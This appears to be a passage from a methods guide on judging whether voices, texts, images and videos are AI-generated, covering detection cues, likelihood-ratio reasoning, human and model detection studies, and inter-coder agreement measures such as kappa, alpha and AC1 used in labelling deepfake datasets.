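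In a voice recording, an analyst listens for breaths before long phrases, pauses where a speaker might stop to think, and room sound that continues through the silences. A synthetic voice may have no breaths, or breaths at unusually regular intervals, and a spliced sentence may have a different echo from its neighbours. But noise suppression removes breaths and room sound from genuine calls, so their absence means little unless the analyst knows how the recording was made.

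Recognising a voice does not show that it is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people took AI clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Listeners do better at judging whether a voice is synthetic than whether it belongs to a particular person. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of human judgement, including three on voices, and listeners beat chance in all three. In one, Korean listeners classified 75.4% of the voices correctly. Ramos suggests that small flaws in timing, pitch and intonation give synthetic speech away.

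### Cues in text

A language model favours probable wordings and those rewarded in training, and it writes for millions of people, so the same habits turn up in otherwise unrelated texts. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked five experienced readers to judge whether news and magazine articles were AI-generated and to explain each verdict. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations, sentence patterns in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. The readers noticed words such as "testament" and "crucial", repeated lists of three, and quoted experts who all sounded alike. One reader noticed recurring names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

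The habits change with the models. OpenAI's o1-Pro, which came out during the study, preferred the names of real people. The readers described AI text as avoiding dashes, but the AI models that Desai and colleagues used as readers in late 2026 treated dashes with spaces around them as a mark of Claude. According to those models, GPT hedges its claims and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list, while Gemini piles up adjectives and mixes straight and curly quotation marks. They took hedging as a sign of AI prose, an explicitly stated moral as a sign of AI ideas, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. Punctuation is a fragile cue because a word processor can change quotation marks automatically.

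Dates mentioned in a text can mislead readers about whether AI wrote it. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that the text must predate language models because of a date in it. When it used this argument on texts with human ideas and AI prose, it classified the prose correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 80% overall, probably because a model that polishes an old essay leaves its dates in place. Opus may have used the dates more to justify its verdicts than to reach them, since replacing every year with "2026" in 190 documents changed at most four verdicts. Human coders can treat the date of a surviving copy as evidence of a text's age, but not a year mentioned in the text.

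### Checking the event

Some of the best evidence comes from checking content against the outside world. If a video shows a real explosion in a city square, other people probably filmed it too. An investigator can also compare the buildings with street photographs, the weather with records, and the length of the shadows with the claimed time of day. The Netanyahu café video was still judged authentic after a detector scored it 96.9% for AI generation, because other pictures of the café matched it.

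A lack of confirmation is stronger evidence of a fake when a real event would probably have produced some. Suppose that 95% of real explosions in busy squares would appear in a second video within a day. Finding no second video is then about 20 times as likely for a fake explosion as for a real one. But a photograph of a cracked plate at home would have no second picture whether it was real or fake, so not finding one isn't evidence either way. Confirming that an event happened also doesn't show that the picture of it is unaltered. Federal agents did arrest Levy Armstrong, for example, but she was not crying as the altered picture showed.

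Ordinary knowledge of how people behave also helps. Tan and colleagues studied photographs like those in civil disputes, including a synthetic image of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. One participant rejected the image because nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four AI models in the study classified it as real with high confidence, and one described its lighting as natural.

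### How far one cue should move a belief

A cue matters to the extent that it is more common in one kind of item than in the other. The likelihood ratio measures this, as $r_A/r_G$ did for provenance records. It is the share of AI items that have the cue divided by the share of genuine items that have it:

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{genuine})}$$

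The names Emily and Sarah, for example, appeared in about 60% of GPT-4o's articles. If they also appear in 5% of human articles, the likelihood ratio is 12. Suppose an editor thinks, before reading an article, that there is a 10% chance it is AI-generated. Among 1,000 such articles, 60 of the 100 AI-generated ones and 45 of the 900 human ones would contain one of the names. Finding a name would therefore raise the probability to 60 in 105, or 57%.

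Now suppose the editor finds a second cue, also present in 60% of AI articles and 5% of human ones. If the two cues are independent within each group, 36 of the 60 AI articles and about two of the 45 human ones have both, so the probability that an article with both cues is AI-generated rises to 94%. If the second cue always accompanies the first, all 105 articles have both and the probability stays at 57%.

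Most real pairs of cues fall in between. If 80% of the 60 AI articles and 40% of the 45 human articles also have the new cue, the probability rises to 73%. In a genuine photograph, smooth skin and a blurred background may both come from a phone's portrait mode, and someone who counts them as two independent signs of AI will be too sure that the photograph is AI-generated. People tend to make this error because each new cue feels like a discovery.

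Judges' errors can overlap in the same way. The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested caught an average of 44% of the synthetic photographs. If their errors had been independent, about 10% of the photographs would have been missed by all four, but 39% were. This is partly because some generators were harder for every model, but whatever the reason, an investigator would be wrong to treat four "real" verdicts as four separate pieces of evidence. People's errors overlapped much less with the models' errors, though people and models still both failed on 15% of the images.

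Not finding a cue is usually weak evidence that content is not AI-generated. In the worked example, 40 AI articles and 855 human ones contain neither name, so the probability that an article without them is AI-generated falls from 10% to 4.5%. The least accurate models in Tan's study most often gave "no visible artifacts" as their explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave a stock reason of this kind for 96% of the images it called real, and it missed two thirds of the synthetic images.

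The starting probability that an item is fake needs as much thought as the cue. Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, points out that deepfakes worry lawyers partly because they are now widespread and easy to make. Easier faking raises the starting probability even if the fakes look no better. An investigator who starts at 50% instead of 10% reaches 92% after the first cue.

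### Which cues have faded

A cue can lose value because fewer AI items have it or more genuine items do. If the share of AI articles with the cue falls from 60% to 15%, the likelihood ratio drops from 12 to 3 and the editor's probability reaches only 25%. The result is the same if the share of human articles with the cue instead rises from 5% to 20%. The name cue has become less common in the output of some models. Words such as "delve" are also losing value because people have started using them more.

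Ordinary viewers recognize synthetic images from some generators much more often than from others. Tan and colleagues asked 136 untrained adults to judge 20 images each, half of them synthetic. The viewers caught 93% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% from Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 52.5% from GPT-Image-1.5, 51% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. All the generators worked from the same descriptions, so differences in subject do not explain the gap.

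The team calls the lowest scores indistinguishable from chance, which is slightly too pessimistic. Viewers also called 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic. Someone who could not tell the difference would flag both kinds equally often, so the scores should be compared with 35.8% rather than 50%. A "synthetic" verdict on a Gemini picture had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which raises a 10% suspicion that a picture is synthetic to 13%, too small a change to act on.

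An old cue for spotting fakes can lead people to reject genuine items, as with receipts. Garbled lettering used to reveal that an image was AI-generated, and advice to check the text is still common. Viewers in the study paid attention to lettering but rejected 51% of the real receipts, often because of creases, warped edges or uneven alignment, which are normal on thermal paper. By contrast, they missed 43% of the fakes among photographs of damaged electronics. Telling people to look harder would probably not help with receipts. The viewers who took longest over a picture were the least accurate, at 61%, compared with 72% for the fastest group.

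Results for video are similar. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional background in AI or video. The viewers recognised 79% of the clips that an AI model had made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI. The researchers infer a general tendency to suspect AI, but the viewers labelled only about 47% of the clips as AI when half were AI-generated, so the suspicion seems to apply to scenery in particular.

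*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 US adults in November 2025 on everyday videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, paired with real footage of the same topics. The viewers were right 62.5% of the time. Both video studies removed the sound, so they did not test whether people notice odd voices or poor lip movement.

The choice of images affects people's scores as much as the year does. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, people averaged 85% on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and those in their twenties averaged 88.5%. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) uses these human scores for comparison. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 users averaged 54% on 120 images chosen to be difficult, spending about seven seconds on each. Neither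 study's average is a general measure of human ability.

The portrait scores are for images from generators available in July 2025. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) warns that cues that worked on older systems may not transfer to newer ones.

### Five readers and 1,783 adults

Russell and colleagues got far better results from people. They collected 150 articles from eight American publications and had AI models write a counterpart to each, using the same title and subtitle and a similar length. Readers saw the articles in five batches of 60, half human and half AI. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, o1-Pro, and o1-Pro with instructions to avoid the habits the readers had described. Readers gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a written explanation for each article, at $2 per article.

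Five people read the first batch. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing, and they caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones as AI. The fifth edited AI text daily and made almost no mistakes. The team then recruited four more people with similar experience, who also did well. The majority vote of these five experts was wrong on 1 of 300 articles, an o1-Pro article labeled as human. None of the 150 human articles were flagged as AI, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%.

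Individual experts were less reliable than the vote. One caught 5 of the 30 o1-Pro articles and none of the 30 disguised ones, because that reader took contractions and slang as signs of human writing. Another flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch as AI-generated. The vote worked because the five experts looked at different things, such as names, quotations or the flow of an argument, so they seldom shared a weakness.

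Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a study in which Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages. Overall, the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated.

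Legal training made no difference. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since participants were most confident about the kind of media they judged worst. Doing the task made them less confident, but the drop was largely unrelated to each person's performance.

Guessing would be right half the time, so to score below chance, the participants must have relied on cues that were misleading for these items. With nearly 50,000 judgements, luck among the participants hardly matters, but 28 items are a small sample of the media people encounter, and a different set could have put the average slightly above chance.

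### Why both results can be true

In both studies, ordinary readers performed close to chance but were confident in their judgments. Russell's four inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the five experts. The experts were a selected group whose skill came from long exposure to AI prose, which legal training does not provide.

The material also favoured the experts. They read whole articles of up to 1,000 words, in professionally edited American English, from three models whose writing patterns they already knew or soon learned. A short passage contains fewer cues. Judging images and audio takes different skills, which Russell's study did not test. The table converts some of the results into likelihood ratios and shows the probability that content is AI-generated after an "AI" verdict, starting from a probability of 10%.

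| Judges and material | AI items called AI | Genuine items called AI | Likelihood ratio | Probability after "AI" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues: inexperienced readers, GPT-4o articles | 57% | 52% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Russell and colleagues: average single expert, GPT-4o articles | 93% | 3.3% | 28 | 76% |
| Russell and colleagues: average single expert, disguised o1-Pro articles | 74% | 7.3% | 10 | 53% |
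| Tan and colleagues: untrained viewers, Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 36% | 2.6 | 22% |
| Tan and colleagues: untrained viewers, Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 49% | 36% | 1.4 | 13% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues: untrained viewers, Veo 3 clips | 43% | 36% | 1.2 | 12% |

Untrained viewers spotted the Qwen pictures as often as the experts spotted the GPT-4o articles, but their verdicts were much less reliable because they also mistook so many genuine photographs for AI-generated ones.

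The link between confidence and accuracy also varies across the studies. In Tan's experiment, accuracy rose from about 30% when viewers rated their confidence 2 out of 7 to 82% when they rated it 7. Some of the pictures came from weak generators, so viewers could be both certain and right about the obvious fakes. Confidence tracks accuracy less closely in a set without obvious fakes. Comparing one person's sure and unsure verdicts may therefore be useful, but trusting the most confident person in a group is not.

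Some claims that people cannot tell human from machine writing rest on thin evidence. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found no significant difference between people's ratings of human and machine-written news text, based on 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people. But about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgements were split the same way, only about 46 concerned human text, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The paper's more useful finding is that accuracy fell after about 30 texts, which suggests keeping sessions short.

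### Expert readers and current models

Nobody appears to have repeated Russell's experiment with the models of late 2026. The nearest evidence on professional readers is in Ramos's review of studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Twenty oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of manuscripts 54% of the time, and 17 medical school admissions readers were right about personal statements 56% of the time. Two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%.

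Ramos concludes that people are generally unreliable, which fits most of the studies, but the review's method hides the exceptions. It calculates margins of error from the number of readers and ignores how many texts each one judged. For two readers who are right 98% of the time, that gives a range of roughly 33% to 100%, so the review does not count them as clearly better than chance. Professional standing is also a poor guide to skill at this task, since only some surgeons, for example, will have spent much time with chatbot prose.

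The newest models' prose still has recognisable patterns. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of the texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. It is unknown whether people can learn to recognise the same patterns. An organisation that wants expert readers should test candidates on recent texts of known origin, use several readers, and repeat the test when new models come out.

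A labelling procedure should also let readers decline to answer. Ji, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts*, had three students label 200 texts, half of them by ChatGPT, as human, machine or undecided. All 106 texts that received a definite label were labelled correctly. This overstates how well the students could judge unaided, since they had agreed little at first and settled their differences in discussion with colleagues who apparently knew the answers. They also left 94 texts undecided, 79 of them by ChatGPT, so a data set that kept only the definite labels would have lost about four fifths of its AI texts, and probably the hardest ones.

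## Coding by several people and measuring their agreement

The students in Ji's experiment settled their differences with colleagues who apparently knew which texts ChatGPT had written. People who label social network posts usually have nobody like that to ask, so researchers have several coders judge the same items separately under one codebook. If the coders mostly agree, the labels depend more on the rules and the items than on who did the coding.

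Rijsbosch and colleagues did this alongside their upload test. Three of them coded 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by hand, and they published the codebook and the agreement figures.

### The procedure

1. Write the codebook, with a definition of each label and examples on both sides of every boundary.
2. Train the coders on items outside the final sample, and rewrite rules that confuse them.
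3. Have every coder label a first batch alone.
4. Calculate the agreement on each label.
5. Discuss the disagreements and revise the codebook. If a rule changes substantially, code the first batch again.
6. Code the remaining items, ideally with two people on each.
7. Settle the remaining disputes by a rule fixed in advance, and keep everyone's original labels.

Agreement figures are meaningful only if they are calculated from the labels coders chose before discussion, because discussion resolves their disagreements. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram by the group AI Forensics, used two coders because its team considered no detector reliable enough for blurry social media images. The two disagreed on about 10% of a first sample and, after discussing it, on about 4% of the later items. Rijsbosch and colleagues revised their codebook several times using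 other posts, then had all three coders label the same 50 posts. The coders then labelled the rest in changing pairs, which makes it harder for two people to develop their own conventions.

### Inside one codebook

The codebook follows guidelines on the AI Act that the European Commission (2026) published in July. Coders first classify a post's visual content as fully generated or manipulated, partially generated or manipulated, showing no signs of either, or unclear. Standard edits do not count, and the Commission's examples of these include cropping, noise reduction and blurring faces. Replacing a face or inserting an object in a way that changes the meaning is more than a standard edit. Under these rules, the privacy blurring in Khanna's football photo would probably not count as manipulation, but the tears added to Levy Armstrong's face would.

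Coders then apply four criteria for a deepfake. The content must depict persons, objects, places, entities or events; these must exist or plausibly could exist; the content must closely resemble them; and it must falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission does not require an intention to deceive. It reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic picture of an invented person can qualify, but a picture of an elephant driving a car cannot. Coders who reserved the word "deepfake" for fakes of real people would count fewer.

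The codebook treats doubt in opposite ways at the two stages. Coders may call a post generated or manipulated only if they see clear signs, after watching the full video if necessary. For the deepfake criteria, coders imagine a viewer with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed, and they answer "yes" when in doubt. This makes sense because the first stage is about how the post was made, while the second is about how it would appear to a viewer. A coder who confused the two would reject a convincing deepfake because of a flaw visible only in slow motion.

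The codebook covers computer graphics and ordinary photo editing as well as generative AI, because the researchers doubt that coders can tell advanced techniques apart. It also counts every digital illustration or infographic as generated or manipulated, even one assembled by hand. The coders placed 177 of the 500 posts in the generated or manipulated categories, but only 141 of these seemed to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered. Quoting 177 as the number of AI posts would therefore overstate it by at least a quarter. The deepfake count is much closer to the number of AI deepfakes, since the coders judged that generative AI had probably produced 72 of the 75.

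### Choices to make before coding starts

An "unclear" label keeps guesses out of the data, but it can also remove the hardest items, as it did in Ji's experiment. Rijsbosch and colleagues treated "unclear" as a valid outcome and ended up with 14 such posts. The generated or manipulated share of their sample is 35% if all 14 are counted as genuine and 38% if all are counted as generated. A report can give both figures in one sentence. If a fifth of the items were "unclear", the two figures would be 20 percentage points apart, and giving only one would be misleading.

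Searching online lets coders check an item against outside evidence, but it makes their agreement harder to interpret, because two coders who read the same fact-check will agree even if it is wrong. Rijsbosch and colleagues sometimes ran searches and checked the posting account when resolving disagreements. Coders can record one label before searching and another afterwards, which lets them use outside evidence and still measure how well they agreed without it.

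Showing coders a detector's score creates a similar problem. Coders are most likely to follow the score when they find nothing in the item themselves, so they will tend to agree on the items for which the detector is the only evidence. Nobody can then use the labels to test that detector fairly. If the score must be used, it is better to add it after coding, as separate evidence with its own error rate. A project that has already shown scores to its coders can hide them from half the team and see how much the labels change.

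Coders can settle disagreements by majority vote, by discussion or by asking an expert. Voting works when coders make different mistakes, as Russell's five experts did. If three coders are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all err on the same items, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Training all the coders on the same list of cues probably raises their agreement but makes the vote less useful.

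An expert's ruling is a better choice when the dispute depends on specialised knowledge, such as how to read a signed manifest, but any mistakes the expert makes will end up in the disputed labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues settled all their disagreements by discussion, which lets one coder point out something the other missed. Discussion also favours the more persuasive or senior coder, and keeping the original labels is the only protection against that.

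### Percent agreement, kappa, alpha and AC1

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two coders gave the same label. If AI posts are rare, two coders who label everything "not AI" without looking will agree completely. Chance-corrected coefficients try to remove the agreement that guessing would produce. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance, they take the form

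$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The coefficients differ in how they calculate chance.

Cohen's kappa uses each coder's own habits. If the first coder labels a share $p_1$ of the items "AI" and the second a share $p_2$, then

$$p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Gwet's AC1 uses the average of the two shares, $q$. For a yes-or-no label,

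$$p_e = 2q(1-q)$$

This can never exceed 0.5.

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead. For two coders and a yes-or-no label, pool all $n$ labels, of which $n_1$ are "AI" and $n_0$ are not. Then

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \frac{2\,n_1 n_0}{n(n-1)}$$

where $D_o$ is the share of items on which the coders differ and $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool differ. Krippendorff's own guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), extends the method to any number of coders, missing labels and numerical scales.

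Suppose two coders each label the same sample of 200 posts. Both say "AI" for 10 posts and "not AI" for 170, so they agree on 90%. They disagree on the other 20, and each coder labels 10 of those "AI". Each has therefore labelled 20 posts, or 10%, as AI. Two people who labelled 10% of posts as AI at random would agree on $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 82\%$ of them, so kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.44$. For AC1, chance agreement is $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, which gives $(0.90 - 0.18)/(1 - 0.18) = 0.88$. The table compares this sample with one in which AI posts are common.

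| | AI posts rare | AI posts common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say AI | 10 | 90 |
| Coders split | 20 | 20 |
| Neither says AI | 170 | 90 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| When one coder says AI, how often the other agrees | 50% | 90% |

### The dispute over rare labels

Many statisticians regard the low kappa in the first sample as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time on whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, yet kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The paper recommends AC1 as a general rule.

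Its own data support a more cautious conclusion. One evaluator found no community trials, while the others found four and six, so there was little sign that they could recognise one. For trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues say the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs. The low kappa therefore reflected a real problem that the high AC1 would have hidden.

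The coders in the first sample have the same difficulty. They agree on most genuine posts, but when one labels a post "AI", the other agrees only half the time. For a researcher who wants to find AI posts, the kappa of 0.44 is a fairer summary than the AC1 of 0.88. AC1 can be high even when coders label posts at random. If two people each labeled a random 5% of posts "AI", they would agree on about 90.5% of posts. Their kappa would be about 0, but their AC1 would be about 0.90.

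The best evidence for AC1 comes from an experiment reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they could count how often two people agreed on a wrong answer. Because a guess was about as likely to be right as wrong, they doubled that count to estimate all agreement by luck. On average, kappa and alpha were about 0.32 below the true reliability, while AC1 was 0.04 above it. When 99% of the correct answers were in the same category, kappa averaged 0.04 and AC1 averaged 0.62, while the true reliability was 0.56.

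On the hardest bars, however, kappa was closer than AC1 to the true reliability. People agreed 52% of the time, but the true reliability was only 0.14. Kappa averaged 0.02 and AC1 averaged 0.39. Recent deepfakes may be more like those bars than the easy ones. People judging the bars also made honest guesses, whereas people judging pictures often share a mistaken idea of what a fake looks like.

It seems best to report percent agreement, kappa or alpha, and AC1 together, with the number of items in each category. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), which compares conversations on a human forum and a forum of AI agents, gives percent agreement and AC1 beside every kappa. It also notes that kappas from a subsample balanced by design cannot be compared with those from its other samples. The same coders can get a kappa of 0.44 or 0.80 depending on how common AI posts are, so a project that tests its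 coders on a set that is half AI posts should not expect the same kappa on a real feed.

The category counts are useful because a coefficient for a rare label may depend on very few items. *Political Advertising in 2022* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2025) gives these counts for 1,550 coded US campaign ads. Coders agreed 98.2% of the time on whether an ad aimed to gather information about viewers, but kappa was 0.12, and only 19 ads had the code. For another code that no ad received, the table gives 100% agreement, a kappa of 0 and an alpha of 1. Both coefficients are meaningless in that case because their formulas divide zero by zero.

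### What MOZAIC measured

*MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) presents 137,745 short clips for testing whether AI models can tell if the picture, the voice, both or neither is fake. The team made the fakes itself, so it did not need coders to label the clips real or fake. Instead, three of the researchers rated 400 of the written explanations, drafted by AI models, of what was fake in each clip, and accepted 99.2% by majority judgment. They measured their agreement with AC1 because "positive judgments dominate", and it was 0.985 for the video explanations and 0.983 for the audio ones.

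AC1 is a reasonable choice here because kappa would depend almost entirely on whether the reviewers rejected the same few explanations. But with so few rejections, we can't tell whether the reviewers could reliably spot a bad explanation. Including some deliberately wrong explanations would have tested that. The 0.985 figure is not evidence that people can recognise a deepfake, and anyone who cites it should say what the reviewers were rating.

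### The agreement behind the 33% figure

The coders in the study by Rijsbosch and colleagues had to judge origin, and they agreed much less. The table shows their agreement on selected fields before discussion. Three people coded the first 50 posts, and two people coded each of the others.

| Field | First round: agreement | First round: alpha | Second round: agreement | Second round: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
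| Main label (generated, partially generated, no signs, unclear) | 74.0% | 0.55 | 83.0% | 0.68 |
| Close resemblance to a real or plausible subject | 98.1% | 0.92 | 78.4% | 0.54 |
| Deepfake, yes or no | 85.2% | 0.68 | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| Text added by the user that mentions AI | 94.7% | -0.02 | 98.0% | 0.17 |

Discussion may have improved agreement on the main label, though with only 50 posts, some of the rise could be luck. It did not improve agreement on the deepfake label. Agreement on resemblance fell sharply, probably because the first-round figure of 0.92 was unreliable. Coders skip that question for posts they have already labelled free of manipulation, so the figure came from a small part of the 50. A project that stopped testing after such a pilot would have been far too confident in its coders' agreement.

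Coders can agree on 94.7% of posts and still have an alpha near zero, as in the field for added text. If two coders tick the box five times in all across 100 posts, never for the same post, they agree on 95% of the posts, but alpha is -0.02. All of their agreement is on posts where neither ticked the box. Added text is either on the screen or not, so whenever two coders differ, at least one must have overlooked it or misread the rule.

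The study's best-known result depends on this coding. The coders found 43 deepfakes among posts on sensitive topics, and 14 of them (33%) carried a platform's AI label. The abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count seems to include labels that creators had switched on themselves. With only 43 deepfakes, the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 48%. The agreement tables combine the posts on sensitive topics with posts that the team found by searching for terms such as "deepfake". AI content was more common in the search results, which tends to raise alpha, so the coders may have agreed less on the posts on sensitive topics.

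Coding errors could have made the 33% labelled share too low or too high. Five posts that the coders had marked "unclear" or "no signs" turned out to carry a platform's AI label. If all five were deepfakes on sensitive topics, the share would rise to 19 of 48, or 40%. But the coders would also have missed convincing deepfakes that had no label, and those can't be counted. The codebook let coders treat visible AI watermarks and captions as evidence of generation, and most posts with a visible mark also had a platform label or a mention of AI in the caption. Openly marked deepfakes were therefore easier to find than hidden ones, so the 33% is probably too high.

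### How much agreement is enough

The most familiar scale is Landis and Koch's from 1977, which calls kappas of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Zhao and colleagues report that other authorities recommend fixed benchmarks such as 0.67 and 0.80. Rijsbosch and colleagues used the Landis and Koch scale and described their agreement as moderate to substantial. However, the main label's alpha of 0.675 is barely above 0.67, and none of the deepfake criteria reaches 0.80 in the second round.

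Applying the scale to AC1 makes matters worse. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, gives an example from psychiatric diagnosis in which the same ratings produced a kappa of 0.565, or "moderate" agreement, and an AC1 of 0.757, or "substantial" agreement. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the scale is inappropriate for AC1. A team that switched to AC1 after a disappointing kappa could move up a category without any improvement in its coding.

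A fixed threshold for kappa can also pass or fail equally accurate coders depending on the share of posts that are AI-generated. If two coders each label 95% of AI posts and 95% of genuine posts correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 90.5% of posts whatever that share is. Their kappa is 0.81 when half the posts are AI-generated, which is above the stricter benchmark, but it falls to 0.61 when a tenth are, which is below the looser one.

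It is sounder to base the threshold on how much error the project can tolerate and the level of agreement that goes with that much error. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) examined how agreement related to error when people timed events in videos. They added random and systematic errors to 300 reference measurements to create 4,900 hypothetical evaluators. The tolerable error depends on the use. An estimate of how common AI posts are can be accurate enough despite many mistakes if they roughly cancel out, but a list that accuses named publishers of faking pictures cannot. Fowler and colleagues release some variables that fall below the usual thresholds, with a warning and the full reliability table, so that users can decide for themselves.

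### Coders who are wrong together

Agreement is the natural test for many things that researchers code. If trained coders consistently agree on which comments count as gossip, there is little more to being right. But whether a model made a picture doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, so coders can agree and still be wrong.

Suppose a codebook tells coders to label any portrait with waxy skin as AI-generated. Out of 100 portraits, 20 are AI-generated, and 12 of those have waxy skin. Beauty filters give 16 of the 80 genuine portraits waxy skin too. Two careful coders label the same 28 portraits as AI, so percent agreement is 100%, and kappa, alpha and AC1 are all 1. But the coders have missed 8 of the 20 AI portraits, and 16 of their 28 "AI" labels are wrong. More training on this codebook would not correct these errors, because the coders already follow it.

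This is a realistic danger, because people do share false beliefs about fakes, as when creases led Tan's viewers to reject real receipts.

When two coders give different labels, at least one is wrong, so the average coder's error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. On the main label, the coders of social media posts disagreed 17% of the time in the second round, so on average at least 8.5% of their individual labels were wrong before discussion. Agreement sets no upper limit on errors, because coders can agree on a wrong label. To find an upper limit, a team can mix items of known origin into the coders' batches without identifying them. It can also estimate error rates statistically from the coders' original labels.

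## How monitors and dataset builders combine the evidence

Coders who all look for the same signs can make the same mistakes, so teams that publish counts or data sets usually add evidence from outside the content. They then need a rule for combining the evidence into one label. Three recent projects chose very different rules.

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that tracks US election advertising, kept a running list of AI-made political ads before the 2026 midterm elections. Two of its directors, Erika Franklin Fowler and Michael Franz, also worked on the coding of 2022 campaign ads described above. For *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) relabelled part of the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects fakes and alleged fakes that have circulated on social media since 2018, to test detectors. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built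 the test set in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from videos, recordings and images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024.

| | Wesleyan Media Project | Lin and colleagues | Chandra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the label | Ads that AI generated or enhanced | Anything fake, including memes, cartoons and simple edits | Anything AI-generated or manipulated |
| How the team finds items | Disclaimers, news reports, an ad-tracking company, staff viewing | Weekly monitoring of five platforms, news reports, other collections | Uploads to a detection website, posts on X that users had flagged |
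| Main evidence | Any one of those sources, with confirmation if only staff suspect AI | Appearance first, then fact-checks and political context | Original sources, fact-checks, visible or audible flaws |
| Who decides | Coders flag, the team confirms | Ten outside labellers, then experts | Seven labellers, with a recheck of 10% |
| Unclear items | Stay off the list | Mostly removed before labelling | Labelled "unknown" and removed |
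| Known gaps | Subtle, undisclosed AI use | Audio, and most fakes from outside US politics | Fakes without a realistic face |
| Result | 220 ads by 11 October 2026 | 214 fake and 18 real images, 146 fake and 27 real videos | 1,975 images, 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio |

The first row matters when combining such collections, because they can classify the same item differently. Suppose a campaign publishes a hand-drawn cartoon of an opponent. Lin's labellers would call it fake, because their instructions generally treat cartoons that way. Chandra's team would discard it, because they kept only images and videos with photorealistic faces. Wesleyan's team would leave it off their list, because nobody used AI. If a generator had drawn the cartoon, only Wesleyan's decision would change. A photograph altered by hand would count as fake in Lin's and Chandra's test sets but would not be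 on Wesleyan's list.

Lin's team also asked general-purpose AI models how likely each item was to be AI-generated. They scored the answers against labels that cover simple edits too, so a correct answer could be marked wrong.

### Any one sign, or several together

Wesleyan's team counts an ad as using AI if the ad carries a disclaimer about AI, if news media or the ad-tracking company AdImpact reported that it contains AI content, or if a member of the coding staff suspects AI use and the team confirms it.

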